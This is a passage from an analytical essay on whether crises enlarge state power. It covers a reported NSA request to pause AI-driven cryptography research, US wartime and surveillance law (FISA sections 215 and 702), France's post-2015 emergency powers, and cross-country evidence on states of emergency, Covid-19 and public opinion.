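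A pause could still be justified if it kept attackers from getting a dangerous method while organizations replaced their encryption. Whether it would do so depends largely on how soon someone else would find the same method. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, and Otto gives the federal deadline as 2030. If the 90-day estimate is roughly right, a pause would cover only a small part of that period. It would help more if the main danger were theft from American companies, which VandeHei reports is one of the officials' fears.

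Securitization partly succeeded among the companies, which accepted that the findings were dangerous and restricted at least some of what people could do with them. It is less clear that the NSA persuaded them. According to Faisal, OpenAI's chief research officer told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". This warning was an example of hypersecuritization from inside a company. Many independent experts rejected restrictions on research, and there is no sign that the NSA sought a vote in Congress, which would have been formal support in Balzacq's sense.

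This is close to a success by the book's lower standard, because officials now have a basis for asking for more. Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and a right to see significant findings first. If these measures became binding, they would be the strictest US limits on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control strong encryption. Securitization has not succeeded by the higher standard, because companies that agree to a request are not breaking any rules.

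The theory describes a leader who dramatizes a threat, but officials tried to calm the public about the same findings that had reportedly led them to ask companies to stop work. The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", although a separate notice from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat", as The Rupture Brief (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*. By December 5, an official had told people not to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026).

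Bigo's account fits this case better. VandeHei reports that the NSA already examines unreleased AI models and occasionally slows their release, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that no other federal agency has the skills to do so. The companies have named no affected algorithm and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot judge whether the restrictions are proportionate. If the reports are accurate, the executive gained some control over companies without declaring an emergency or asking a legislature or court.

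### Prediction or description

The four elements were easy to fill in afterwards in this case, but it would have been harder to predict in the summer of 2026 that cryptography research would be the part of AI treated as an emergency. The theory risks becoming circular if researchers infer from the government's action that an audience accepted a claim, and then use that acceptance to explain the action. To avoid this, they need separate evidence of acceptance from before the measure, such as votes, surveys or internal messages.

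The choice of cases is another weakness. Jan Ruzicka complained in *Failed Securitization* (2019) that scholars mostly study successful attempts to get a problem treated as an emergency. If so, they cannot tell whether the conditions they find, such as a trusted speaker, are less common in failed attempts.

The open letter of 2023 and the NSA's reported request are roughly comparable, since both proposed a pause in dangerous AI research. The letter, from people without public office, called for a halt to all training of the most powerful models. The request came from an intelligence agency, went to a few companies and covered one branch of mathematics. The theory predicts that the request was more likely to succeed, but so does common sense, and two hand-picked cases cannot show which is the better guide. A proper test would record many security claims as people make them, score each on the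 theory's three conditions before anyone knows the outcome, and check whether claims with high scores lead to extraordinary measures more often.

Wæver defends the theory in *Politics, Security, Theory* (2011) by saying that he never meant to offer a causal law. An audience can always refuse, so no list of conditions settles the outcome in advance. He values the theory because it shows that calling something a security matter is a political choice for which the speaker is responsible. In *Securitization as a Causal Mechanism*, published the same year, Stefano Guzzini argued instead that securitization can help explain events as a process that operates in some settings and not in others. He argued that researchers can trace this process through a case without being able to forecast the next one.

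Both defences are reasonable, but neither would let a forecaster put a probability on emergency powers after an AI disaster. The theory is more useful for deciding whom to watch, namely the people who must agree to a measure. A new surveillance law needs the agreement of legislators, who debate at least partly in public, but a pause in cryptography research needed the agreement of a few company executives, and the public didn't hear about it for months.

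## What wars, depressions and terrorist attacks did to state power

The United States went through two world wars and the Great Depression within thirty years, and the federal government took new powers each time. How much of that power it gave back depends on whether one counts money or laws.

### Two world wars and the Depression

The table gives US federal spending as a share of national output. The figures are rounded from budget records, and those for the First World War also use later estimates of output.

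| Crisis | Before | Peak | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 1.5% (1916) | 23% (1919) | 3% (1924) |
| Depression | 3% (1930) | 11% (1934) | 10% (1940) |
| Second World War | 10% (1940) | 43% (1943–44) | 11% (1948) |

Less than a tenth of the increase remained after each war, but most of the increase during the Depression lasted. However, unemployment was still high in 1940, so the Depression had not really ended when the next crisis began.

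Federal spending rose from its 1948 low back to about 20 percent of GDP by 1953, when the country was fighting in Korea and arming against the Soviet Union. The ratchet from the Second World War therefore looks almost absent in 1948 but large in 1953, though part of the later rise belongs to the Cold War. Higgs puts spending by all levels of American government at 7.5 percent of GDP in 1913, 12.1 in 1920, 19.7 in 1937 and 27.0 in 1960. These figures look like a steady climb only because they skip the wartime peaks.

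Some of the laws the United States passed during the First World War outlasted it. In 1917 and 1918 the federal government drafted men into the army, ran the railways, fixed the prices of wheat and coal, and jailed people for speaking against the war. It returned the railways to their owners in 1920, and Congress repealed the Sedition Act, the harshest of the speech laws, a little over two years after the armistice. But the Espionage Act of 1917 is still in force, and so is the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed to stop commerce with Germany. President Franklin Roosevelt relied on the latter in March 1933 to close every bank in the country during a peacetime financial panic.

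Only some of the powers the federal government gained during the Depression lasted. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which let industries draw up price and wage codes that became binding once the president approved them. The agencies that gave jobs to the unemployed closed during World War II, when few people were unemployed. Social Security and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, still exist. Power shifted to Washington partly because other levels of government were weak. A reader commenting on a post at Econlib (2020) pointed out that local governments in most states had run out of money for relief.

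During the Second World War a US federal office set most consumer prices, and families needed ration stamps for meat, sugar and petrol. Most rationing ended soon after the war, and the last of it, on sugar, ended in 1947. Ending price controls took a political fight. Congress let them lapse in the summer of 1946, then revived a weaker version. Ranchers held back their cattle, meat disappeared from the shops, and President Truman dropped most of the remaining controls in November, days after his party lost both houses of Congress.

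Income tax withholding outlasted World War II. Congress introduced it in 1943, requiring employers to deduct the tax from each paycheck. The war had expanded the income tax from about 4 million people to more than 40 million, and withholding made it practical to collect. This greatly increased state capacity but didn't remove any check on the executive.

The legal precedent for one of the war's worst abuses stood for decades after the abuse ended. In 1942 the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them US citizens, and confined them in camps. The last camp closed in 1946, but the Supreme Court, which had upheld the removal in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), did not disown that ruling until 2018.

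Controls generally ended fastest when millions of people encountered them every day and disliked them. Those that lasted funded something popular, gave somebody an income, or attracted little notice. Tax withholding doesn't fit this pattern well, because it lasted even though nearly every worker encounters it.

### The Church Committee and the reforms of the 1970s

The US government secretly continued one form of wartime surveillance after the Second World War. During the war, military censors could read telegrams entering and leaving the country. In August 1945 the army asked the three main telegraph companies to keep handing over copies, and they did so for thirty years, first to the army and later to the NSA. No statute or court authorized this. The project, code-named SHAMROCK, ended in May 1975, after congressional investigators started asking questions.

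Those investigators worked for Senator Frank Church's committee, which examined the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. The committee found that the executive branch had consistently watched people without warrants because of their politics rather than any real security concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). In the most notorious case, the FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him a recording with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

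Both houses of Congress then set up permanent intelligence committees, and the attorney general issued rules that limited the FBI's investigations of political groups. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Until then, presidents had ordered national security wiretaps on their own authority, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). FISA created a special court where the attorney general could obtain a warrant by showing probable cause that each target was a foreign power or its agent.

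This reversal imposed some checks on the executive but left the agencies largely intact. The circumstances were unusually favourable. Watergate and the Vietnam War had destroyed much of the public's trust in presidents, the abuses had occurred under both parties, and no recent attack had frightened people. The court in the new system sat in secret and heard only from the government's lawyers, a weakness that mattered later.

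### Phone records after September 11

President George W. Bush signed the PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Congress set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire in 2005, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. Section 215 was one of the two that remained temporary. It let the FBI ask the FISA court for an order to obtain business records relevant to an investigation.

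The NSA's bulk collection of American telephone records, the best-known use of section 215, began in late 2001 on the president's authorization alone, which he renewed every thirty to forty-five days. In May 2006 the FISA court agreed that section 215 could cover the programme, and it then renewed its order about every ninety days. So the emergency measure became routine and gained a legal check, though a weak one.

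The records contained the numbers, date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. An analyst could search them starting from one number, once one of twenty-two designated officials had found a reasonable suspicion linking it to terrorism. The search returned every number in contact with the first, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second group. If each phone had been in touch with 100 others, with no overlap, a single search would have reached about a million phones.

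Most Americans learned of the programme on June 5, 2013, when *The Guardian* published the first story based on documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. That August, the FISA court issued its first opinion explaining why the programme was legal, more than seven years after first approving it.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency in the executive branch, reviewed classified briefings and documents and concluded in January 2014 that section 215 did not authorize the programme. It found that the records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and that the section allowed only the FBI to obtain records. It also found that treating all the calls in the country as "relevant" would make the word meaningless. Congress had twice postponed the section's expiry while the programme ran, but the board did not accept this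 as approval, partly because the public could not have known what Congress was renewing. Two of the five members disagreed with the legal conclusion.

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, they had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The records also supplied extra leads on known suspects and sometimes showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. The board saw no sign of deliberate abuse.

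The finding does not prove that the records could never have helped, because seven years is a short time to test a programme meant to stop attacks as rare as those of September 11. But the agencies had a strong incentive to show the board their best examples.

Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records with the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, after a federal appeals court found the programme unlawful. Under the new system, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the surveillance court's approval to search for a number and its contacts. The agency still received hundreds of millions of records a year, but shut the system down in 2019 after repeated technical problems. The oversight board later reported that this version had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation.

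Section 215 itself expired on March 15, 2020, almost by accident. The House had passed a renewal on March 11. The Congressional Record (2020) shows that the Senate passed a 77-day extension on March 16, but the House had left town without acting on it, according to the digital rights group EFF. In May the Senate voted 80–16 to revive the powers until December 2023, according to JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (2020). President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the vote. The power lapsed even though majorities in both chambers had voted for some form of renewal. Without the sunset clause it would have continued, because its opponents never had the votes to repeal it.

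*Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* notes that grandfather clauses preserved the expired powers for some purposes. The clauses covered investigations that had begun before the deadline, and terrorism investigations can last for years.

### Section 702, from secret programme to expired law

The Bush administration also intercepted the contents of international calls and emails without going to the FISA court, whose procedures it considered too burdensome. Press reports exposed this in 2005. The administration then asked the court for permission, and in January 2007 got an order that let the government itself decide whom to target. When the order came up for renewal that spring, the court insisted on approving each target. Officials complained of an "intelligence gap", and in August Congress passed a 180-day stopgap law. Section 702 replaced it in July 2008.

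The stopgap led to a programme that has lasted eighteen years. Congress set a new end date each time it renewed section 702. It passed one extension, in December 2023, as part of the annual defence bill (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension*, 2024).

The renewals both restricted and expanded the government's surveillance powers. The 2024 renewal made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026). It banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target and tightened the rules for FBI searches. It also added drug trafficking to the subjects on which the government may collect intelligence, and extended the duty to help with surveillance to many more companies, including those that merely have access to communications equipment. The official targets already include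 hackers, according to a fact sheet by Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee. A government that still had this power would not need a new one to monitor foreign criminals who use AI.

Most of the argument is about Americans' messages, which agencies collect when an American writes to a foreign target and which the FBI can search without a warrant. Between 2020 and early 2022, the bureau made more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules, including searches for protesters, journalists and political donors, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. After the FBI changed its procedures, its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to official counts in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Goitein (2026) warned in testimony to Congress that the FBI had failed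 to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) examines a case in which a federal judge in New York ruled that the FBI needed a warrant for some of its searches.

While these searches fell, the programme grew from about 89,000 foreign targets in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025. The increase could reflect more threats, more accounts per person or a lower bar for choosing targets, but the totals alone don't show which.

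The evidence that section 702 is useful is much stronger than it was for the phone records programme. The oversight board that had dismissed that programme found section 702 valuable in 2014 and again in 2023, although in 2023 its majority saw far less value in the searches for Americans and wanted a court to approve them. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the government attributes more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing partly to section 702. This figure measures how much officials use the programme, not how much they would lose if they needed a court order for each target.

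The board is a fairly weak check. It had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, and in January 2025 President Trump removed its Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

In April 2026, Republican defections defeated extensions of Section 702 for eighteen months and for five years, and Congress passed only two short ones, the second for 45 days (Michigan Public, 2026). Democratic support then collapsed when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for his loyalty, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Section 702 expired on June 12. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said this was likely to be its first meaningful lapse. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Michigan Public that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid.

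According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government will generally need an individual order, based on probable cause, for each surveillance target unless Congress acts before the FISA court's existing approval expires on March 17, 2027. That would return the law to roughly where it stood in 1978. But in June two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. If a president issued such an order and the courts allowed it, the executive would face fewer checks than it did under the statute.

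In November, supporters tried to restore section 702 before the newly elected Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach renewal to the defence bill again. Himes, who favours renewal, warned that early in 2027 Congress would pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant requirement for years, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). By late November Congress had not settled the matter. Even if Congress restores section 702, the deadline has given critics bargaining power they would not have had over a permanent law.

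### France after the 2015 attacks

France shows another way for emergency powers to survive. On November 13, 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, and President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a law dating from the Algerian War. The police could now search homes without a judge's approval, and they carried out more than 4,000 searches. The interior minister could confine people to their homes. Within weeks the government was also using house arrest against environmental activists who had no connection with the attacks, because it feared they would disrupt a climate summit.

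France's parliament extended the state of emergency six times. Two days before it ended on November 1, 2017, President Emmanuel Macron signed a bill that put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials could still confine terrorism suspects, but the area had to be at least as large as the suspect's town, and the confinement could last no more than a year in total. Searches now needed a judge's permission. Parliament initially set these powers to expire, then extended them, and made them permanent in 2021.

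France's executive ended up with lasting powers that it had not had in October 2015 over people whom no court had convicted of anything. Supporters could fairly say that these powers were narrower than the emergency powers they replaced and had better safeguards. A researcher who counted only states of emergency would miss them and record a complete return to normal.

Some attempts to expand state power failed. French President François Hollande wanted to write the state of emergency into the constitution and strip convicted terrorists of their French nationality, but he dropped both plans in March 2016 when the two houses of parliament could not agree on a text. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, also struck down parts of the emergency law, including the power to copy data from computers during a search.

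### The crises that left little behind

These cases are famous largely because something changed. In September 1920 a bomb on Wall Street killed 38 people, the deadliest terrorist attack in the United States until then. Congress passed no lasting new security law in response, and within six months it had repealed the wartime Sedition Act. The influenza pandemic of 1957–58 killed roughly 100,000 Americans, and few people could name a power that the government gained from it. Governments sometimes even relax their controls during a crisis. The Econlib post, though generally pessimistic about Covid-19's effect on the size of government, noted that federal and state authorities had suspended many regulations to cope with the pandemic.

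If historians are more likely to write about crises that gave governments lasting new powers, their readers will overestimate how often this happens. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 of 100 crises have this result, and that historians write about 18 of those 20 but only 8 of the other 80. Readers would find lasting powers in 18 of 26 cases, or 69 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent.

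Secrecy has the opposite effect, because some powers that appear to have ended may still be in use today. A historian writing in 1970 would have counted the wartime inspection of telegrams among the powers that had ended, although it was continuing in secret, and one writing in 2012 would have known little about the bulk collection of phone records.

A single case also cannot show what would have happened without the crisis. Phone records and emails became far cheaper to store and search after 2001, and intelligence agencies would probably have wanted more of them even if the September 11 attacks had not happened. The attacks plausibly explain why the NSA began collecting them when it did and why officials bypassed the FISA court. They explain much less of the growth in collection since 2013. To learn how often shocks enlarge state power, researchers need a list of shocks chosen without regard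 to what governments did next.

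## What cross-country statistics show about states of emergency

Formal declarations of a state of emergency are easy to count, so researchers can include even those that historians have forgotten. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 did so during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. But leaders choose whether to declare an emergency, so the number of declarations doesn't show how many shocks occurred.

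### The 75 percent estimate

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. Erosion here means a measurable decline in elections, rights or checks on the executive.

An earlier version of the study put the figure at 59 percent. The same two researchers explain in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) that they compared democracies under a state of emergency with democracies that had none, after allowing for influences such as economic development and inequality. They measured decline using scores from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), an institute in Gothenburg that draws on the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts. The scores showed 54 cases in which a democracy eroded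 substantially or broke down. Both versions of the study link states of emergency to democratic decline, but the change from 59 to 75 percent suggests that the exact number depends a good deal on data and method.

Neither percentage is the chance that an emergency will damage a democracy. If, hypothetically, 2 in 100 democracies began to decline in a normal year, a 75 percent increase would raise that to 3.5 in 100. The researchers also reported that when a state of emergency coincided with a significant decline, democracy eventually collapsed in 86 percent of cases, but that figure excludes emergencies that passed without a decline.

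The experts who score countries usually know when one has declared a state of emergency, and some may lower its score for the declaration itself. That would produce a correlation between emergencies and lower scores even if nothing else had changed.

### Leaders who would have taken power anyway

The larger problem is that leaders who already intend to weaken checks on their power have more reason to declare an emergency. Suppose that half of 200 democracies have ambitious leaders of this kind. Half of the ambitious leaders declare an emergency, but only a quarter of the others do. One in ten ambitious leaders goes on to damage democracy, whether or not they declare an emergency, and none of the others does.

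The 75 countries with an emergency would then have 5 declines, or 6.7 percent. The 125 countries without one would also have 5, or 4 percent. A researcher would find that decline was 67 percent more likely under a state of emergency, although in this example the emergencies had no effect. Adjusting for wealth or inequality would not help, because neither measures what a leader intends.

A coup attempt or an insurgency may also damage democracy directly, so a decline that follows an emergency declaration may not be due to the declaration. In Turkey, President Erdoğan declared a state of emergency after a failed coup in 2016. According to Good Authority, his government jailed more than 40,000 people, fired more than 140,000 and shut down 1,500 civil groups. The emergency let him issue decrees with the force of law, which must have made the purge faster and wider. But Turkish democracy had been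 weakening for years, and Erdoğan would probably have moved against his opponents after the coup attempt even without emergency powers.

Other errors make emergencies look safer than they are. When a leader undermines democracy without declaring an emergency, the comparison group looks worse. The Israel Democracy Institute says the Indian government's many presidential orders amount to undeclared rule by decree, and it dates Hungary's rapid democratic decline from 2010, a decade before the pandemic. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding up the growth of the state and weakening democratic politics, and that emergency powers are a less likely route. If so, studies of emergency declarations miss much of the damage. Even so, the 75 percent figure probably overstates the effect of emergencies, because leaders' ambitions are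 so hard to adjust for.

There is some evidence that governments time their declarations politically. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) covers 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. More terrorist incidents made a declaration more likely, but governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, presumably because they expected voters to dislike such declarations. Repression generally rose substantially after a declaration. Countries already under a state of emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. This could mean states of emergency don't prevent attacks, or that governments declare them where they rightly expect more violence.

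*Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that countries whose constitutions made it easy to declare an emergency declared more of them over natural disasters, but not over political turmoil. Governments that feel threatened by unrest apparently declare emergencies whether or not the constitution makes it easy. Emergencies over turmoil were also more likely during an economic crisis, which is relevant because AI-driven job losses could lead to riots.

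### Shocks that leaders cannot choose

One way around the problem is to study events that politicians cannot cause or schedule. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) uses storms that hit island countries between 1950 and 2020. Some islands lie in the path of storms and others, such as Iceland, do not, and nobody can predict the number or severity of storms a year ahead. The paper compares the change in an island's democracy score after a storm with the change in islands that had none, allowing for each country's permanent features and long-run trend.

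Storms reduced the score by about 4 percent in the following year. If that is a share of the islands' average score, about 4.7 on a scale from −10 to 10, the drop was only about a fifth of a point. Scores were hardly falling before the storms, which makes it less likely that the drop merely continued an earlier decline. The effect remained when the researchers excluded islands that never have storms.

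Their explanation is a bargain in which the government provides relief and citizens put up with tighter control. Their example is Rafael Trujillo, who had been president of the Dominican Republic for less than a month when a hurricane killed 2,000 people in 1930. Trujillo organized relief promptly and imposed martial law, which lasted until 1934. By then he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground.

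This is the best evidence here that a shock itself can weaken democracy. But it measures the effect of storms whether or not anyone declared an emergency, so it cannot show how much the declaration adds. The finding also may not apply to larger countries, since the researchers found no such effect in the average coastal or landlocked country.

Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* separates emergencies by cause in consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018. Emergencies declared over domestic man-made events were associated with a decline in democracy, while those declared over natural disasters were not. If the legal powers alone caused the decline, some decline should also follow floods and earthquakes. The contrast suggests that the conflict, or the leader's motives, causes much of the decline. Natural-disaster emergencies may also be shorter and involve narrower powers, which would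 produce the same contrast. AI-enabled crime and unrest over lost jobs would both be man-made, so emergencies declared over them would fall in the group associated with democratic decline.

A third approach is to find a factor that strengthens emergency powers and that the current leader did not choose. *Emergency Powers in Democracies and International Conflict* uses the level of detail in a country's constitution, and finds that democracies with stronger emergency powers are more likely to enter international conflicts. Researchers could use the same method to study backsliding, but it would work only if a constitution's level of detail had no other connection with the health of a democracy. That is doubtful, because drafters who distrust their politicians may write more detailed constitutions.

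### Covid-19 as a test

The pandemic reached almost every country within a few months, and no leader chose its timing. That makes it a better test than most emergencies, though it left no large group of unaffected countries for comparison.

Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, tracked 144 countries from March to December 2020. They scored seven kinds of violation of democratic standards:

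- discrimination
- breaches of rights that a government may never suspend, such as freedom from torture
- abusive enforcement
- emergency measures without a time limit
- excessive limits on the legislature
- official disinformation
- restrictions on the media

An index combines these into a score from 0 (no violations) to 1 (the worst possible). A lockdown counted as a violation only if it was indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced. Postponing an election did not count in itself.

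Only 14 countries had no violations. Ninety had major violations involving the media, and some governments also passed laws against false information. Fifty-one countries imposed emergency measures without a time limit at some point. In 29, the government severely undermined the legislature's ability to hold it to account. Six had widespread police abuse. Autocracies scored worse on average, but their scores overlapped with those of democracies.

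The next question was whether countries that broke the standards saved more lives. In simplified form, the main model was:

ln(deaths) = a + b × ln(deaths last quarter) + c × (violation index) + controls

Deaths are reported Covid-19 deaths per million people. The natural logarithm, ln, stops a few countries with very high death rates from dominating the result. The controls included health spending, the share of people over 65 and how democratic the country was in 2019. If violations saved lives, c should be clearly negative. It was slightly negative, with a p-value of 0.524, meaning that if there were no relationship, a result at least this far from zero would occur about half the time.

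Countries that restricted the media reported fewer deaths, but the researchers suspect that this was mostly due to under-reporting. They repeated the test with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the average for the previous five years, and again found no significant link with the overall index, though those figures covered only 63 countries and none in sub-Saharan Africa. Countries with abusive enforcement had more deaths, either because violence made people less willing to obey the rules or because police were harshest where people were already ignoring them.

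Edgell and colleagues also checked for reverse causation, in which high death rates push governments into violations. Deaths in one quarter did not predict the overall index in the next. However, their null result combines opposite patterns, since violations were associated with more deaths in the third quarter of 2020 and fewer in the fourth. The study weakens the claim that governments had to break democratic standards to protect the public. It provides little evidence about lockdowns or central coordination, which a government could impose without breaking those standards.

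In natural disasters from 1990 to 2011, more people died, for a given number affected, in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power. This is only a correlation, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if wider powers saved lives.

### Which measures ended

Violations eased or held steady in most countries during 2020. Between the second and fourth quarters, the index fell in 55 countries, stayed the same in 66 and rose in 14. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) extended the work into 2021 and found that violations had declined over time but remained high in the Middle East and North Africa and in Asia and the Pacific. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reports that 83 states had no violations or only minor ones in the second quarter of 2021, up from 48 a year earlier.

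Elections also recovered after the first few months of the pandemic, when most of the disruption occurred. Governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*.

The data in the V-Dem Institute's *Pandemic Backsliding* project stop in June 2021, when many countries still had restrictions, so they can't show how many of those restrictions outlasted the pandemic. The United States ended its national emergency over Covid-19 in April 2023. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government declared a new emergency in May 2022, a week before the pandemic one ended. Parliament had amended the constitution that same day to allow an emergency over a war in a neighbouring country.

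Contact-tracing systems, which recorded who had been near whom, show how a temporary tool can gain a second use. Singapore launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020 and assured people it would use the data only to trace infections. By January 2021 nearly 80 percent of residents had signed up. That month a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, because ordinary criminal procedure law already let them demand it. The police had obtained data this way in a murder case.

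For almost a year, the promise had offered less protection than people thought. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder and terrorism. The government shut the system down in 2023 and said it had deleted the identifiable data, except for records connected with the murder case.

Germany's official app stored contact records without names on people's own phones, so the police had no central list to demand. But in late 2021, police in Mainz obtained data from Luca, a private app for checking in to restaurants and events. They wanted to find witnesses to a death, although German law forbade using the data for that.

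### Courts, legislatures and time limits

About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and Bjørnskov and Voigt score these provisions from 0 to 1 on how much power they give the executive. Half of the score covers how easy it is to declare an emergency, based on who can declare one, who has to approve it, and what grounds are allowed. The other half covers what the government can then do, such as suspend rights, dissolve parliament, censor the media or seize property. Democracies and autocracies have the same average score, 0.31, so the wording of constitutions is probably not the main reason emergencies are less dangerous in democracies.

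Formal safeguards have become more common. Between 1950 and 2017, the share of emergency constitutions that require someone other than the declarer to approve a declaration rose from 44 to 56 percent. The share that set a time limit and require the legislature's consent to extend it rose from 19 percent in 1979 to 36 percent in 2017.

The evidence is better that institutions limit abuse when they work in practice. Peltz found that abuse was less likely where the high court was independent and where opposition parties could investigate the government, though the design of the emergency provisions also mattered. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of research on the pandemic, cites a study that found a lower risk of backsliding where the rule of law was stronger.

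Studies have found mixed evidence on whether legal text alone affects how governments respond to terrorist attacks. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (2022) found that governments were more likely to increase repression after attacks if the constitution gave them more discretion. But their *Is Constitutionalized Media Freedom only Window Dressing* (2021) found that written guarantees of media freedom or judicial independence did not reduce the press restrictions that follow attacks. Their *Much Ado about Nothing* (2025) concluded that the attacks themselves, rather than counterterrorism laws or constitutional limits, drive what governments do.

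International law also limits emergency powers. A United Nations treaty on civil and political rights lets a government suspend some rights in an emergency if it formally declares one and notifies the UN. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that most states did not use these suspensions to increase abuses, and that the suspensions helped limit abuse in states that were not already backsliding. However, governments that notify the UN are probably already more law-abiding, so the notice itself may have little effect. The same doubt applies to strong courts, which tend to exist in countries where leaders have long accepted limits on their power.

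Time limits are the least tested of these safeguards. In December 2020, 43 countries still had emergency measures with no time limit. V-Dem's index counts a missing time limit as a violation in itself, so it cannot show whether setting an end date leads to fewer abuses later. To find out, researchers would need to follow similar emergency measures with and without end dates for several years and record when officials stopped using the powers.

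Stronger checks can also hinder useful emergency measures. According to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, courts and parliaments in many democracies weakened emergency measures, and in some cases courts made governments withdraw quarantine or testing rules that were useful against the virus.

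## Whether frightened people ask for more control

Leaders who want new powers after a disaster will get them more easily if the public supports them. Many people expect that support because frightened people want protection and worry less about their rights. Surveys from after September 11 and from the pandemic partly support this view, but most of them measured what people would tolerate rather than what they wanted the government to do.

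### After September 11

Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, surveyed just over 1,400 Americans in the months after the September 11 attacks. People who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less, but those with little trust in government were less willing to trade liberty for security, however threatened they felt. African Americans were also much less willing, which is understandable given the FBI's surveillance and harassment of Martin Luther King.

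One research project produced nearly opposite headlines about whether Americans would trade civil liberties for security. Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reported that 84 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, yet most would not give up liberties to prevent one. In early 2003 the researchers surveyed 679 of the same people again, and beSpacific's *New Survey Indicates Americans Remain Fearful of Terrorism* described Americans as willing to compromise. Both headlines could be accurate, because people accept some measures and reject others.

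*Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (Huddy, Feldman and colleagues, 2005) separates two reactions to terrorism that most surveys combine. Perceived threat is the belief that another attack is likely. Anxiety is how often a person feels scared, worried or frightened. The study surveyed 1,549 adults by telephone between October 2001 and March 2002. Around 86 percent were concerned about another attack, but only 18 percent said the September 11 attacks had shaken their sense of safety a great deal.

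The table shows overall support for four positions and how much that support differed, in percentage points, between people with very low and very high levels of each reaction, other things being equal.

| Position | Overall support | Effect of threat | Effect of anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| National identity card | 56% | +24 | +9 (not significant) |
| Government monitoring of ordinary people's calls and emails | 31% | +16 | +7 (not significant) |
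| More military action, even with heavy US casualties | 72% | +21 | −14 |
| Approval of President Bush | 90% | +10 | −8 |

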